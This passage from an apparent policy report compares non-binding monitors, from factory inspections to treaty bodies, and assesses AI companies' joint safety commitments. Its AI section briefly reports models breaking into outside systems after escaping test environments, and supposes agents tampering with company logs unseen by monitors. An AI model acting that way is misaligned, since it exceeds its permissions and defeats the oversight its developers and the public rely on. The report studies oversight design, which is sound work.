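The certifiers may have checked companies' management systems when they should have checked their pollution. An industry representative told the Duke Chronicle that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). A company can have an excellent system for managing pollution and still pollute heavily. Gujarat's auditors, by contrast, measured the pollution itself. A certifier of an AI company's safety procedures could similarly confirm that the company has a process for reviewing alarms without finding out whether anyone acts on them.

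### Two schemes in Bangladesh

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Western clothing companies responded with two inspection schemes. H&M, Primark and other mostly European buyers signed the Accord, a legally binding agreement with trade unions. Walmart, Gap and other North American companies set up the Alliance, which they led themselves.

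Both schemes sent engineers to factories and published their progress. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2017) counted 2,334 initial inspections under the two schemes. It estimated that the schemes covered about 63% of the 5.1 million workers in export factories, which left almost 1.9 million outside both.

| | Accord | Alliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repair plans fully completed after three years | 2 of 1,667 factories | 24, or 3% of its factories |
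| Problems repaired, by each scheme's own later count | 84% | 89% |

The figures for completed plans come from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Three years after Rana Plaza*, and those for repaired problems come from Quartz's *Two garment factory disasters a century apart*. The two measures differ because a factory that fixes 59 of 60 problems has a 98% repair rate but an incomplete plan, and the remaining problem could be a missing fire exit.

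The Alliance did slightly better on both measures, although the Accord was the binding agreement. But each scheme counted its own repairs against its own standards, so the Alliance's higher percentages could reflect easier standards or more generous counting. ISHN's *Bangladesh blowback* reports criticism that Alliance companies could keep using the inspection procedures and auditors that had failed to prevent earlier disasters.

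Another objection to comparing the schemes is that their factories and buyers differed. Companies willing to accept legal liability may have cared more about safety from the start, or may have bought from larger suppliers that could better afford repairs. One investigation partly avoided this problem by looking at 175 factories that belonged to both schemes. According to the summary in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh*, the Accord's reports showed that more than half of these factories still lacked suitable fire exits or an approved alarm system, or had major structural problems. The Alliance's website described many of the 175 as "on track". The Alliance disputed the investigation's findings.

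Both schemes described the same buildings, so differences between the factories cannot explain the gap. The gap suggests that the Alliance's public reports were more lenient, though the two schemes may also have updated their records at different times. But the comparison cannot show which scheme led to more repairs, because each of these factories was under pressure from both. It cannot isolate the effect of legal force either, since the schemes also gave unions different roles.

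Legal obligations also applied mainly to the buyers. Quartz notes that both agreements relied on the brands' power over factory owners. A factory that refused to make repairs could lose its buyers, whether or not they had signed a binding agreement. Both schemes therefore had some power over the factories they inspected, so comparing them is a poor test of monitoring with and without enforcement power.

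Under the Accord's binding terms, buyers had promised to make sure money was available for repairs, but none of the factory managers whom LSE researchers interviewed reported receiving loans or other help. The Accord also needed Bangladesh's permission to operate. In 2018 the country's High Court ordered it to stop work by the end of November, Just Style reported, and a local council of factory owners, unions and brands later took over. By September 2026 the International Accord reported an average repair rate of 81% across 1,766 factories.

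Factories appear to have become safer. Devex's *5 years after Rana Plaza, worker safety has improved* reports that fires killed 414 garment workers between 2006 and 2009, while about 40 workers died in safety-related incidents in the five years after Rana Plaza. The timing and the repairs, which included fire doors and new wiring, support the view that the schemes helped. But the government also had its own inspection programme, and the collapse itself may have made factory owners more careful.

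### Why the nuclear institute is hard to assess

Between 1987 and 1996 the American chemical industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. A researcher who studied only Responsible Care's members might have credited the programme with much of this. King and Lenox avoided that mistake because they could also compare members with companies that had not joined. Nobody can make the same comparison for INPO, because every American nuclear utility belongs to it. The NRC, the insurers and the utilities also changed their approach after Three Mile Island, so INPO's share of any later improvement is uncertain.

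People who regard INPO as a success disagree about why it succeeded. Claims Journal attributes its success to private peer review and the involvement of chief executives, and specifically not to penalties. Devanney emphasises shared liability for accidents. King and Lenox point to the regulator, and note that INPO has twice chosen to show the NRC its own assessments. They also cite Rees's observations that the nuclear industry had fewer companies than the chemical industry and that regulation limited competition between nuclear companies. These conditions were all present at once, so we cannot tell from INPO's overall record which mattered most.

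Peach Bottom narrows the possibilities somewhat, because it shows that peer review and attention from senior leaders were not always enough, even in an industry with few companies and shared insurance.

But one failure does not show how often private warnings fail. Suppose INPO warned 20 plants and 19 of them quietly fixed their problems. The public might hear only about the twentieth, because the other 19 would never have been shut down or had their INPO correspondence sent to the NRC. A researcher would need INPO's confidential files on all 20 to work out the success rate.

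## Treaty monitors that report on governments but cannot compel them

Treaty monitors leave a fuller public record than INPO because they report to many governments and often publish their findings. They also have less power behind them. A regulator can close a nuclear plant, but no authority has comparable power over a country, so a treaty monitor depends on how other governments, banks or the public respond to its reports.

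### Nuclear inspections in Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is often cited as a model for an international AI agency. It checks whether states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Each state declares its material and facilities under a safeguards agreement, and inspectors check the declarations on site. The agreement is legally binding, but inspectors cannot force a state to let them in. If a state refuses, the agency's Board of Governors, made up of 35 governments, can find it in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them.

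On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance. Since 2019 Iran had repeatedly failed to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites, according to the agency report reproduced in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities on 13 June, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency stopped inspections when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors at the end of the month. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

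The agency estimated that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the attacks began. A bomb needs uranium enriched to about 90%. Inspectors have not been able to verify the stockpile's size or location since the attacks.

The attacks that began a day after the board's finding would have stopped the inspections anyway, so the agency's loss of access is weak evidence of the finding's effect. The events of the following autumn are somewhat better evidence. Iran had passed a law in July suspending cooperation, but in September it signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. By 19 November it had let inspectors into almost all the undamaged facilities, according to a statement by the agency's head, Rafael Grossi (IAEA (2025)). But Australia, Canada and New Zealand complained in *Agenda item 5(f): NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (Australian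 Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna) that Iran had refused many visits to undamaged sites.

On 20 November the board asked Grossi to report before each of its regular meetings on the location, quantity and enrichment level of Iran's uranium. Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day. The board's request was probably not the only cause, because UN sanctions on Iran had also returned that September. In 2006, Iran had likewise stopped applying a protocol that gave inspectors wider access when the board first reported it to the Security Council. Both reactions resemble the earlier worked example in which the threat of penalties reduces access.

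In June 2026 the board demanded that Iran restore full cooperation. Three months later, four governments complained in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that Iran had ignored the demand. Grossi told the board in September that the agency was "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities" at Iran's declared facilities, The Jerusalem Post reported. That month, fifteen months after the finding of non-compliance, the board reported Iran to the Security Council, a step the EU described as required by the agency's statute.

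Access had barely improved by 13 November. Inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant, in September, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, and Grossi was asking Iran for "incremental steps" towards the inspectors' return. A second war, which began in February 2026, had also damaged nuclear sites. Two months is too short to judge the referral, but neither the board's resolutions nor the prospect of Security Council action had reopened the sites that mattered most.

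The agency could still tell governments what it did not know. In its November report, it stated that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use. This prevented Iran from presenting a lack of adverse findings as a clean record, though it was not evidence that Iran had diverted any material. A monitor of AI companies would need a similar right to say publicly when a member denies it access. Otherwise, a company could hide its worst problems from the monitor, and the public might take the monitor's silence as approval.

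### A banned gas over eastern China

Iran could prevent anyone from verifying its uranium by keeping inspectors out. Gas released by factories is harder to hide, because the wind carries it to other countries.

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, requires governments to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Governments report their own production and use of these chemicals. By 2010 the treaty had banned new production, for nearly all purposes, of one of them, CFC-11, which manufacturers had used in insulating foam. But in 2018 scientists reported that global CFC-11 emissions had been rising for several years. Some emissions were expected because old foam and refrigerators still leak the chemical, but a sustained rise suggested that somebody was making it again.

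*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) traced part of the rise to eastern China, using measurements from monitoring stations in several parts of the world, including Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. According to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*, CFC-11 concentrations at those two stations spiked when polluted air passed over them, and the spikes grew after 2012. Stations outside Asia showed no such growth.

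A spike shows that a source is somewhere upwind. To find out where, the researchers used weather data to model how pollution plumes travel, as they explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. The models pointed to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Annual emissions there were about 7,000 tonnes higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, an increase that accounted for 40% to 60% of the global rise.

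The method could not identify the factories or even the industry responsible. It also left roughly half the global increase without a known source, because the stations did not cover every region. The Conversation (2019) argued that filling these gaps would let scientists identify future violations faster. In this case, eastern China released about 28,000 extra tonnes between 2014 and 2017, at 7,000 tonnes a year, before anyone had published where the emissions came from.

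Emissions then fell quickly. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021) used the same two stations and put eastern China's emissions at about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, compared with about 7,200 tonnes per year before the rise. Few monitors can show this clearly that a problem has been corrected. The measurements that revealed the rise also showed that it had largely stopped, so nobody had to rely on China's account of what it had done.

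It is less clear how much of the decline the exposure caused. Rigby and colleagues published in May 2019, too late to explain most of a fall already visible in that year's emissions. Earlier publicity is a better explanation. According to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*, the New York Times and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already reported that Chinese foam manufacturers were using CFC-11. Chinese authorities had also found and closed some illegal production facilities by the time the paper appeared.

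The scientists had no power over those factories, but the Chinese government did. It probably had much less reason to protect a few foam and chemical producers than Iran had to protect its enrichment programme. The case is good evidence that independent measurements can lead to correction when a government loses little by fixing the problem. We can infer little from it about what would have happened if the government had wanted to keep producing CFC-11.

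Outsiders can get comparable evidence about an AI company by testing its released models. They can measure much less about an unreleased model that runs only on the company's own computers, which is one reason for proposals to verify commitments through hardware.

### Counting ceasefire violations in Ukraine

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose observers visited Armenian polling stations, sent a much larger mission to Ukraine in 2014, when government forces were fighting Russian-backed separatists in the east. The mission began with 100 civilian monitors, who were promised "safe and secure access throughout Ukraine" under its mandate, according to the OSCE. By January 2022 it had 673 monitors from 43 countries, including 25 from Russia.

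The OSCE's monitors in Ukraine were unarmed. They patrolled, operated cameras and drones, and published daily reports in English, Ukrainian and Russian. The OSCE's *Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine* (2022) states the limit of their role: "It is up to the sides to stop the fighting."

| Year | Ceasefire violations recorded |
| --- | --- |
| 2016 | 320,130 |
| 2017 | 401,336 |
| 2018 | 312,554 |
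| 2019 | 299,633 |
| 2020 | 134,767 |

The yearly totals from 2016 to 2020 add up to almost 1.5 million recorded violations of a ceasefire that both sides said they accepted. The figures come from the OSCE for 2016, Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *OSCE SMM* for 2017, the OSCE's *2018 Trends and observations* for 2018, its *2019 Trends and observations* for 2019, and Kyiv Post for 2020.

These totals include only the violations the mission observed, so a new camera or a blocked patrol could change the count even if the fighting stayed the same. In 2018, the mission recorded about 63% of violations at night, mostly through cameras and monitors at forward bases. It also faced more than 1,000 restrictions on its movement in both 2018 and 2019, excluding those due to mines, and almost 850 in 2020. The share of restrictions in areas outside government control rose from 83% to 96% over those years,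 so the mission probably had a less complete view of the separatists' side. The 2020 figures come from Ukrinform's *SMM faced freedom of movement restrictions almost 850 times last year*.

Changes over a few days are easier to interpret because the mission's equipment and access were less likely to change much in that time. The two sides renewed their ceasefire commitment five times in 2018. Violations fell by 77% on average after each renewal, but within seven days they were back to half their level before the renewal, and after 15 days they exceeded it. The first renewal in 2019 lasted four days. The second, in July, cut violations by 80% and held for 40 days.

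A new ceasefire on 27 July 2020 was much more successful, reducing the daily average from 623 violations to 33. The monitors were present before and after, so their presence alone cannot explain the drop. The sides could stop most of the shooting when they chose to. Ukrinform's *OSCE* reported that by December 2021 the mission was recording about five times as many violations a day as a year earlier. Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022.

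The mission did much better with smaller promises. In 2021 it monitored 896 "windows of silence", local pauses in the fighting that let crews repair or maintain water, electricity, gas and phone services. Crews worked at 104 sites that served about 5.3 million civilians. People on both sides of the front line needed the water, and soldiers gave up little military advantage by pausing briefly. This fits Downs and colleagues' argument about undemanding promises. It also shows that a monitor can help hostile members coordinate even when it cannot make them keep their main promise.

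Fighting might have been worse without the monitors, but there is no similar front line without a mission to compare. The violation totals do show that accurate, frequent and public reports were not enough to make either side keep the ceasefire.

The mission's mandate also needed the agreement of every OSCE government, and Russia refused to extend it on 31 March 2022. The OSCE (2022) announced four weeks later that it would close the mission. Three of the mission's staff later spent more than six months in detention in Donetsk and Luhansk. A monitor that needs every member government's consent to continue can lose its mandate just when a member commits its most serious breach. A fixed term would prevent this failure, though it would not have protected the staff.

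### Lists that banks can read

Neither side in Ukraine lost much when the mission reported another violation. A bad report from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body founded in 1989 to combat money laundering, is supposed to cost a country money by influencing banks and investors. FATF's recommendations are not binding, but teams of experts review whether countries follow them, and FATF publicly lists countries with serious weaknesses.

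A country on FATF's "grey list" has promised to fix its weaknesses within agreed timeframes and accepts closer monitoring (FATF, *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring*, 2026). FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against only the worst offenders. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020) noted in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do* that it had only ever done so for Iran and North Korea. Any harm to the other listed countries would have to come mainly from banks and investors staying away.

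Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, tested whether banks move money away from countries that FATF lists. She used quarterly data from 2010 to 2015 to compare cross-border bank liabilities, mainly deposits and debt securities, when countries were listed and when they were not. She found that banks did move money away, and that listing significantly increased the number of countries with laws against financing terrorism. If this is right, FATF can punish countries by giving banks a reason to worry, even though it has no enforcement power of its own.

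Case-Ruchala and Nance repeated Morse's banking analysis and found that its sample left out most of the listed countries. The model dropped a country's data for any quarter in which a control variable, such as an economic indicator, was missing.

| Version of the test | Listed countries included | Observations | Bank liabilities while listed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morse's model | 10 | 656 | Significantly lower |
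| Same sample, no control variables | 10 | 656 | Significantly lower |
| Full sample, no control variables | 47 | 2,680 | No significant difference |

The result barely changed when they removed the control variables and kept the same ten countries, but it disappeared when they added the other 37 countries. They also looked at foreign investment in shares and bonds, which investors can sell quickly, and again found no effect.

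This seriously weakens the claim that listing generally drives money away, but it does not show that listing never does. As Case-Ruchala and Nance acknowledge, the full-sample test leaves out the control variables, so it cannot separate the effect of listing from other economic changes. Morse's theory also applies where countries compete for international capital, and countries with complete economic data may be the ones most closely connected to foreign banks. If so, the ten could have suffered real losses that are hidden in the average for all 47.

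One reason for the small effect may be that a FATF listing adds little to what banks already know about their clients in a country. Banks can buy detailed risk profiles of individual clients, and they must consult many lists besides FATF's.

Listing could still change governments' behaviour if they believe it will hurt them. A finance minister who expects foreign banks to leave may pass a new law without waiting to see whether they do. The threat works as long as governments believe it, but that belief could fade if enough countries spend years on the list without being hurt. New laws are also an incomplete measure of success, because a country can criminalise terrorist financing and never investigate anyone.

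FATF's members have been uneasy about coercion. In 2000 they began naming countries they considered uncooperative, 16 that year and 8 more the next. They stopped adding names after 2002 and had removed every country by 2006. They then suspended the process, largely because the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund had criticised it. By then, some of the listed countries had complied with FATF's standards, but others had done so only partly or not at all.

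### Peer reviews of anti-bribery laws

The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, which took effect in 1999, requires member countries to make it a crime for their companies to bribe foreign officials. Members send experts to review one another's laws and prosecutions. A country can respond to a report about it but cannot block publication. The reviewers cannot fine a government for failing to prosecute, so the convention relies on embarrassment and pressure from other members.

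Nathan Jensen and Edmund Malesky tested whether this affected companies in *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements* (2018), using surveys of foreign companies in Vietnam. Some were from countries that had joined the convention and some were from countries that had not. Managers rarely admit to bribery, so the surveys asked how many activities on a list their company had engaged in, not which ones. A randomly chosen group received a list that also included paying a bribe. If companies reported an average of 1.5 activities from the shorter list and 1.7 from the longer one, about 20% must have paid bribes, though nobody could tell which companies had.

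Jensen and Malesky compared the answers from before and after the convention's members began a tougher round of reviews around 2010. Bribery by companies from member countries fell relative to bribery by other companies. Permanent differences between the two groups' habits cannot explain why the gap changed when it did.

Other events could have widened the gap. Britain's stricter Bribery Act took effect in 2011, for example, though pressure from the convention's reviewers had helped bring it about. Companies from non-member countries might also have started paying more bribes once their rivals became cautious, just as false registrations in Ghana moved to areas without observers. That would widen the gap without making member companies any more honest.

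The companies risked prosecution by their home governments as well as embarrassment. The study therefore supports the idea that a monitor can strengthen enforcement by putting pressure on whoever has the power to enforce. It gives much less support to the idea that monitoring works without penalties.

### Would they have complied anyway?

Comparing countries that accept monitoring with those that refuse it is misleading if the willing ones already intend to comply. Suppose 60 of 100 countries would keep a promise whatever happened and 40 would break it. Fifty of the first group and ten of the second sign a treaty with a monitor, and the monitor has no effect on anyone. Of the 60 signatories, 83% keep the promise, compared with 25% of the 40 countries that did not sign. A researcher who compared only these two rates would wrongly credit the monitor with the difference of 58 percentage points.

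Governments that accept one of the International Monetary Fund's rules promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that had accepted the rule were much more likely to keep payments free. Jana von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that governments tended to accept the rule once they were able to comply, as the Fund encouraged them to do. When she accounted for this, the rule's apparent effect was much smaller.

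FATF's lists have a different selection problem. FATF can list countries against their will, but it chooses those with weak controls, which may also have other financial troubles that keep investors away. It also places a country on the grey list only after the government promises to improve. If grey-listed countries then pass new laws faster than others, part of the difference may be because their governments had already decided to pass them.

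Jensen and Malesky's design handles selection bias better, because countries had joined the convention years before the tougher reviews began. The CFC-11 measurements avoid most of this bias, because the stations recorded emissions whether or not the country upwind had agreed to monitoring. Studies of AI companies will rarely have either advantage. Companies that invite outside evaluators may already be the most careful. If so, a simple comparison with companies that refuse would exaggerate how much the evaluators achieved.

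### Evidence, publication and someone able to act

The CFC-11 and anti-bribery cases are the most encouraging of the five. In both, members could not suppress the findings, and a government had power over the companies responsible. China could close factories, and members of the anti-bribery convention could prosecute their own firms.

The mission in Ukraine could publish daily, but no government was willing and able to make both sides stop. The IAEA could appeal to the Security Council, but Iran controlled the evidence the agency needed. Publication and escalation both matter, but they don't make up for the lack of other conditions, such as access to evidence or a government willing and able to act. FATF falls between these cases because it can publish a list over a country's objections, but the banks that are supposed to act on the list may not do so.

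AI companies making a joint commitment could give its monitor the right to publish from the start. Securing evidence that a company cannot withhold would be harder, and finding someone to act on it would be harder still. In the cases where correction followed, the monitored government could order private companies to change. Frontier developers that monitor each other have no such authority, so the closest equivalent would be a government that reads the monitor's reports and is prepared to use its powers over the companies.

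## What AI companies promised together, and who checked

AI companies made joint safety commitments at the White House in 2023, at a summit in Seoul in 2024 and at the White House again in September 2026. None of the three sets of commitments included a common monitor, even one that could only observe. Apart from the companies themselves, those who checked were mostly academics and journalists reading what the companies chose to publish.

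| Arrangement | What the companies promised | Who checks | Common monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Eight commitments on safety, security and public trust | Each company reports on itself | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Mainly safety frameworks for frontier models | Each company reports on itself | None |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and board oversight | An auditor that each company hires | None |
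| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Still at the planning stage | Undecided | Possible, if it launches |

### The promises of 2023

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made the first set of promises in July 2023. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, to share information about risks, to reward people who report flaws, and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards.

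The July version covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company that trailed the leaders could release a new model that the promises didn't cover. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. The promises were supposed to last until regulation on the same issues took effect.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, carried out the first comprehensive check. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence that each of the 16 companies had met each one by the end of 2024. They accepted only evidence the company itself had published.

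The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% (25 of the 30 indicators), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Part of the promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
| --- | --- |
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Report what their models should not be used for | 15 |
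| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Test models for every type of risk the commitments list | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Companies did best on the promises that required the least sacrifice. Wang and colleagues point out that the market already rewards companies for reporting what their models can do. Downs and colleagues would have predicted this pattern. Because of it, the 53% average is weak evidence of how well companies keep promises that go against their interests.

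Protecting model weights was the weakest area. Eleven of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on it, and none met all three indicators. The paper gives the average as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results, but only 17% fits the company scores. An average of 22.9% would require 11 of the 48 available points (three per company), and the five companies that scored above zero could have earned at most two each, or 10 in total.

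The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places and averaged 74%. The other ten companies averaged 41%. The Forum publishes technical reports meant partly to help companies keep voluntary commitments, so membership may have helped. But the members were also among the largest and richest AI developers, and all six had signed in the first round. Inflection, the only other company in that round, scored 37%, so signing early did not guarantee a good score.

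### What the scores leave out

The study scores companies on what they publish, so a company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it scores zero, and one that publishes a good security policy but ignores it gets full marks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have kept promises without publishing evidence, and that only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly. Secrecy is also easier to justify for security than for most of the other subjects, so the security score, the lowest in the study, is one of the hardest to interpret. Still, for each of the three security indicators, at least one company had published evidence, so the others could probably have disclosed something.

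Some high scores are equally hard to interpret. Companies scored best on labelling AI-made images and audio, averaging 92%, but half of them made no models that generate either, and most of that half got the points anyway. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did things that worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

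The wording of the promises also made them hard to score. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 judgments, compared with the roughly 50% expected from coin flips. The whole team then settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from promises such as "advancing privacy", which almost any company could claim to keep in some sense. Other promises didn't suit the companies that made them. For example, several signatories mostly did not develop models and had few weights to protect.

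The study found that public evidence was missing, which may or may not mean that the precautions were missing too. It scored the companies only once, so it cannot show whether any of them improved after seeing their results. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they had done about each part and what they would have done anyway. That distinction matters because several companies were already testing their models before they promised to.

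Repeated scoring might achieve more. Ranking Digital Rights, a research organisation, has scored technology and telecommunications companies since 2015 on how they treat their users' rights. According to Wang and colleagues, a later analysis used internal documents and interviews to study the 2018 index and found that campaigners had made good use of the results. This shows that a scorecard can reach people who want to put pressure on a company, but not that the companies gave in to pressure.

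Journalists also checked on the companies' commitments. According to Wang and colleagues, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories in 2024 what they had done, and six replied. The magazine found progress on testing and labelling, but less on sharing information and letting outsiders report flaws. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that the outlet asked all 16 companies after the 2024 presidential election whether they would keep their promises to the outgoing administration. Only some said they would. Inflection said its commitments remained, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. FedScoop also noted that Google and Salesforce had published progress updates, but that it was unclear whether companies had done any of this because of the pledge.

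None of these checks recorded a company fixing a shortcoming because an outsider had pointed it out, possibly because nobody went back to look. The available evidence doesn't show how often outside scoring leads to corrections, so it would be a mistake to treat the rate as either zero or 53%.

### Seoul and the right to an explanation

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 centred on safety frameworks, documents that set out how a company will test its models and what it will do if they turn out to be dangerous. Each company wrote its own framework and could rewrite it.

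In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) assessed the 2023 and Seoul commitments together with the companies' own frameworks. One test was accountability, which in Rost's account requires that outsiders can see what a company does, that some body can make the company justify it, and that the same body can impose consequences. Rost judged that the commitments met none of these requirements. When Anthropic revised its framework in May 2025, some observers thought it had weakened several commitments, but no outside body could object or demand an explanation.

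These are one analyst's ratings, as Rost stresses, and they mix joint promises with policies that companies adopted alone. Rost rated correction somewhat more favorably, because several companies had delayed or restricted a model after their own tests, without a monitor. But outsiders hear about such cases only if the company mentions them, and they can't tell how many other test results led to no action.

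A monitor without enforcement power could still have the power to demand a justification, which is the second part of Rost's test. It could not have stopped Anthropic from revising its framework, but it could have asked for the reasons, published them with its own view, and asked the other members whether they accepted the change. The laboratory results on disapproval suggest that this last step matters, yet nobody arranged for the Seoul signatories to respond to each other this way.

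The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, came closest to filling the gap. But Rost notes that companies can stop cooperating with it at any time, and that no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a company refuses pre-release testing by the institute. An international network of such institutes, set up at Seoul to coordinate testing, has also weakened since the United States withdrew from joint testing.

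### The White House Accord

The 2026 accord followed several security incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models entering other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from test environments. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed that their models reached beyond test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page agreement at the White House. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists several people who attended but did not sign, including the heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon.

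The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, in training and in use. These should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
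3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. According to the text, turning the four steps into law may eventually make sense.

This clearly improves on the 2023 promises, which had no outside auditor and gave nobody the job of following up. The fourth layer is especially welcome. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A team that reports only to those executives can expect them to brush aside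 its warnings too. INPO's president eventually wrote to the board of Peach Bottom's owner for a similar reason.

The accord says much less about the auditor. The National Law Review points out that the accord doesn't set qualifications, a test of independence or methods, or require anyone to publish the results. It also doesn't say what the board committee must do about a serious finding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the government does not appoint a common auditor. Each company hires its own, as factories did under Gujarat's usual system. AI evaluators may well be more honest than the auditors there, but they will face a similar temptation, and the accord doesn't provide for anyone to repeat their measurements.

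The auditor also only has to judge whether the controls work as intended, and the company decides what they are intended to do. If a company designs its monitoring to catch only attempts to break into outside systems, an auditor could truthfully report that the monitoring works even while agents tamper with the company's own logs. Responsible Care's certifiers may have had a similar problem.

Another weakness is that the promise is joint, but each of the six companies has its own auditor, which reports privately to that company's board. Google may therefore never learn of a problem that Meta's auditor found. The companies could compare results at their regular meetings, but the accord only requires them to discuss standards. In practice, the accord works as six separate promises with similar wording, and each company has to trust that the other five are keeping theirs.

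### Dates without a penalty

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories and announced some, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026).

| Date | What the companies are to have done |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team and hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a process for putting internal controls in place, including controls on models that access systems in unexpected ways |
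| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to monitor, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. Wang and colleagues found such precise, checkable promises missing in 2023. The companies "committed" to the minimum standards, but only "aim" to hold the board meeting by the end of January.

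The order of the dates is also odd, because the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards. A company could hire an auditor and agree the scope of its work before anyone has settled what the auditor should check against. An auditor that joined early could help the company write better standards, but it would then be auditing standards it had helped to write.

Four weeks is also a short time to find an auditor, agree on access and sign a contract. OpenAI has an advantage because it began admitting outside assessors in November. A company starting from nothing could most easily meet the deadline by signing a contract that covers very little, and the public would see the same announcement as for a broader one. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the end-of-year date as a deadline set by the task force, but the White House statement, as CNA reported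 it, named no consequence for missing it.

### Could the government enforce a voluntary promise?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the accord has more force than it seems to. Because the companies made their promises in public, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, might be able to punish any that break them. The government would then have some means of enforcement, and companies could still change their methods as the technology changes. Cato also expects the audits to help courts tell recklessness from bad luck after an accident.

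The argument is strongest for statements of plain fact. If a company tells its customers that an independent auditor has tested its controls, and no auditor has, the statement is false and an investigator can prove it. It would be much harder to prove that controls were not "robust", the word the accord uses. The minimum standards due in January could help, because it is easier to show that a company has broken a written standard. But a company that fears the FTC then has a reason to write standards it is certain to meet.

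The FTC would first have to find out about the breach, but the accord sends the auditor's findings to the board, not the government. The FTC might learn of the breach through a whistleblower, a leak or an accident. Otherwise, it would know roughly as much as Wang and colleagues did when they scored the 2023 promises from public documents. Of the four links, the threat of an FTC case could strengthen correction, but reporting would remain weak. Reporting might even get weaker, since a company's lawyers may prefer an auditor who puts less in writing.

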